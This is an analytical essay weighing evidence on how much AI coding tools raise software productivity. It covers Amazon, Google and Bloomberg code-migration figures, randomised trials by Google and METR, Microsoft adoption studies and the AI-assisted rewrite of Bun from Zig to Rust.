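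AWS's later statements support this reading. *How generative AI is transforming developer workflows at Amazon* repeats the figure of 4,500 developer-years without new evidence, but adds that the tool made possible large-scale modernisation that "previously seemed impractical". As at Bloomberg, some of the time saved may be for work that nobody would have done without the tool.

AWS still reports savings relative to forecasts. In a testimonial for AWS Transform, a newer tool, Air Canada says it modernised thousands of small cloud programs in a few days, with an 80% reduction in "expected time and costs".

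## What the figures show about software productivity in general

Other writers have begun to use the migration figures as evidence for larger claims. Kini and colleagues attribute the 50% and 80% from Google's identifier migration, and the 87% from its JUnit migration, to Gemini for Google, the company's customised LLM, and use them to address how far such a model can raise software engineering productivity. But they give no results for an ordinary LLM on the same migrations, so the figures can't show what the customisation added.

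The same paper contains a much better test of the customisation. In September 2025, Google randomly assigned 29,000 developers to either the customised model or standard Gemini, without telling them which. Developers with the customised model needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation, and about 17% more of the code they accepted from it survived into the final submission. Both groups had AI, so even this test can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

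Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) restate the Google developers' estimate as "roughly a 50% reduction in elapsed migration effort" in *SDAD*, a technical report on writing detailed specifications for AI agents. They mention that the estimate came from the participants, but "elapsed" wrongly suggests that somebody timed the work. They also credit the LLM with speeding up the writing of edits, while the 50% covers the whole system.

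### From one migration to all software work

Suppose migrations take 10% of engineers' time and an LLM halves that. This frees 5% of their time, and if they spend it on other work at their usual pace, they finish about 5% more. Even a tool that completed every migration instantly would free only 10% of their time.

A single migration can save very little work compared with the total a large company does. If three Google developers finished a project in one year instead of two, they saved about three developer-years. That is about 0.01% of the work that the 29,000 developers in Google's test do in a year. Google has run other migrations, but it would take a great many of this size to noticeably raise the company's overall productivity.

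*Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026), a study of about 500 participants using a coding agent over five months, puts code-related tasks at 30–40% of total project time. Halving the time spent on these tasks would therefore free only 15–20% of project time.

Migrations also suit LLMs better than most software work. The old code shows what the new code has to do, there are often tests to check it against, and the same instructions can work for thousands of files. Companies have also tended to report on favourable migrations. Amazon chose its first thousand applications carefully. Bloomberg tried its approach in five technology areas, but Corchero and colleagues describe only the two that grew into long campaigns. They warn that the team may have attempted easier groups of projects first. They also cite a benchmark in which LLMs' pass rates fell from 91.3%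 on projects under 10,000 lines to 15.3% on those over 50,000.

A team could save half its time on a well-chosen migration and still get much less help with designing a new feature or tracing the cause of an outage.

### Bloomberg's two campaigns

Bloomberg's study gives the most detail on what happens after an LLM has written the edits. Previously, a central team would announce a low-priority migration, publish instructions and leave every other team to carry it out, so each team ran into the same problems separately. In the new approach, the central team put its instructions into a pipeline that generated the code, and the teams that owned the code reviewed and deployed the changes.

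One campaign moved C++ projects from an in-house build system to CMake, a standard one. The other moved Python packages out of a shared environment, so that each package would carry its own dependencies. By 30 June 2026, when every code change was at least two months old, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | C++ | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
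| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |
| Total | 2,039 | 294 |

The 729 merged changes are 31% of the 2,333 that the pipelines produced. The campaigns have completed fewer than one in ten of their about 8,600 candidate repositories (separately stored projects).

Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two campaigns to testing. The C++ pipeline compiled each project and ran its unit tests before opening a code change, so reviewers mostly saw build files that already worked. The Python pipeline could check little more than whether a package built and its help command still ran. In Python, the name a program uses for a library can differ from the name of the package that supplies it (`PIL` comes from `pillow`). If the pipeline picked the wrong package, the error might appear only when the owners deployed the program. Testing may not explain the whole difference,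 because the C++ projects were also more alike, their campaign started earlier, and a part-time engineer helped with reviews.

The merge counts leave out some successes. Owners rejected Python changes in 51 repositories, but they later did the migration themselves in 34 of those, reusing most of the generated code in 14. Developers often closed a change and made a new one because they couldn't edit the original. Counting all 34 would more than double the number of Python migrations.

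Most of the remaining changes were left pending. Neither campaign had a deadline, and the owners had to review the changes and take the risk for benefits that were distant and spread across the company. Corchero and colleagues think better code generation would not have changed the merge rates much.

The team's estimated saving was well over a thousand person-days, or nearly six developer-years, but building the pipelines and reviewing the changes could use up much of it. If six people had worked full-time on the pipelines for six months, they would have used three developer-years. If owners spent half a day reviewing each merged change, that would take another one and a half developer-years, leaving a little over one. The figures for pipeline work and review time are illustrative, because Bloomberg has published neither. The net saving would be larger in a second round, since the pipelines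 already exist.

Review time is also rising outside migrations. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from Faros AI, a company that measures how software teams work. By May 2026, the data covered 22,000 developers, whose individual gains had lasted. But review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. This doesn't show that the downsides outweighed the gains, because even a steep percentage rise in review time can amount to few hours if reviews were short to begin with.

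Surveys can easily miss the time engineers spend on colleagues' AI-generated material. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked engineers how many hours their own AI tool had saved or lost them, a question that excludes this time. At Bloomberg, the same question would leave out all the owning teams' work.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Merging Bloomberg's low-priority migrations mostly didn't free time that engineers had planned to spend on them, but the company still gained something. METR (2026) offers a way to separate these two effects, using an engineer who spends four hours writing four documents and four hours writing four code changes. AI then halves the time per code change. The gain depends on which day's work is the basis:

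- **The old tasks.** The original day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%.
- **The new tasks.** The engineer keeps working eight hours and now writes eight code changes. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 12 hours, a gain of 50%.

The gain in value normally lies between the gain on the old tasks and the gain on the new tasks. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The gap between those two gains widens as AI gets faster. If AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks.

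A total such as Amazon's 4,500 developer-years is a new-tasks measure, which counts how long all the work done with AI would have taken by hand. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, used the same approach on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked LLMs to estimate how long each merged code change would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the core contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

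Bloomberg's results give a rough idea of what the extra work was worth. The experts estimated that a manual C++ migration would take about two person-days. The owners hadn't thought it worth that much time, but they did think the finished change was worth reviewing and deploying. Its value to them was probably between the time needed for review and deployment and two person-days. Its value to Bloomberg as a whole may have been higher, because a team has little reason to count benefits to others when deciding how to spend its own time.

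Bloomberg has 729 fewer migrations to do, and the migrated projects should be cheaper to maintain. Counting only the hours freed would leave out these benefits, but crediting the company with six developer-years would probably overstate them.

People who use AI also report that it increases their speed more than the value of their work. In METR's early-2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI made tasks three times faster, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects some of these answers were too high as well.

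### What controlled trials found

Randomised trials don't require a guess at how long the work would have taken without AI, because chance decides who uses it. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, assigned 96 Google engineers to do the same task with or without three AI features. The features completed code as the engineer typed, adjusted pasted code to its surroundings and made edits from written instructions. The task was to add a logging service to unfamiliar code, and it ended when all the tests passed. The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114. Adjusting for differences between the engineers, such as seniority, raised the estimated saving to 21%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

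METR's trial the following year gave a very different result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI on each. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

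The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) reported the results the next February. The study covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial | Effect of AI on time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 (Paradis and colleagues) | 21% less | 40% less to 3% more |
| First METR trial, early 2025 (Becker and colleagues) | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
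| METR follow-up, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR follow-up, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considers its follow-up results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and lower pay may have put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore didn't measure these 90% savings, which are as large as those in the most impressive migration reports.

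*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. The correction raises the overall speed-up from about 6% to 20%, but its assumptions were chosen to favour a high number.

The larger and more recent studies mostly observe people who chose to use AI. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who were using coding agents in the week of 5 January 2026. They used data on colleagues who never used the agents to predict how many code changes these engineers would have merged without them. Over the next 16 weeks, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain showed no clear sign of fading. If the code changes were the same size as before and the engineers worked the same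 hours, each change took about 19% less time.

That condition may not hold, since engineers can raise their count by submitting smaller changes. The adopters may also have differed from their colleagues in ways the method couldn't capture, although a check using a false start date found no effect. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) tested several explanations, including smaller changes, using data on 16,223 Microsoft engineers and an earlier tool. They still found that engineers completed more code changes for the same amount of coding time when they used the tool more. Both research teams work for Microsoft, which sells these tools.

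Some of the extra output was again work that people would previously have skipped. One engineer told Murphy-Hill and colleagues about making "larger changes that I never would have taken on in the past", such as splitting a huge test project into five files.

A saving of around 20% in ordinary work is compatible with a 50% saving on a migration. A trial like METR's averages over many tasks, including some where AI helps little. A migration team picks one suitable job, and can spend weeks improving its prompts and checks because it will reuse them thousands of times. Google's 50% also includes time saved by search and test automation, whereas Google's trial changed only the AI features.

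The migration figures are also less reliable because the time a migration would have taken by hand is usually estimated by people who built or used the system, whereas developers' time in a trial is measured. Trials also leave out some of the work. Google's ended when the tests passed, before anyone had to review the code or put it into service.

Neither kind of study provides much evidence about the work needed to maintain the code later. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website using either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that left them to write the code themselves. The agent made them more productive, but they understood the resulting code less well.

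### Bun's rewrite in Rust

Agents in late 2026 can take on much larger jobs than the tools in those trials. By May, METR was describing agents that could complete some days- or weeks-long software projects without help. One of the largest public examples is the rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to do the rewrite. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, about 50 automated workflows generated more than a million lines of Rust, and the rewrite took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year to do it by hand. He also disclosed that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

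At $300,000 per engineer per year, the rate used earlier for Asana, a team of three would have cost $900,000 for a year. The AI bill plus 11 days of one engineer's time comes to about $178,000, or 80% less. Compared with a team of five, the saving would be 88%. Both savings depend on Sumner's estimate that the rewrite would have taken a year by hand, and there is no hand rewrite to check it against.

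The Bun rewrite probably wouldn't have happened without AI. Sumner thought that doing it by hand would mean a year without bug fixes, security fixes or new features. He attempted it because he was tired of worrying about crashes, so its value depends mainly on how much more reliable Bun becomes. The year of engineering he avoided is a poor measure of its value.

The speed also depended on careful preparation and checking. Sumner's process included trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers look for faults (Willison, 2026). Bun already had an extensive test suite, so the agents could check the new version against the old program's behaviour, as Bloomberg's C++ pipeline did by running each project's existing tests. A new feature has no tests until somebody writes them, so 11 days for half a million lines of existing code is a poor guide to how quickly agents can build something new.
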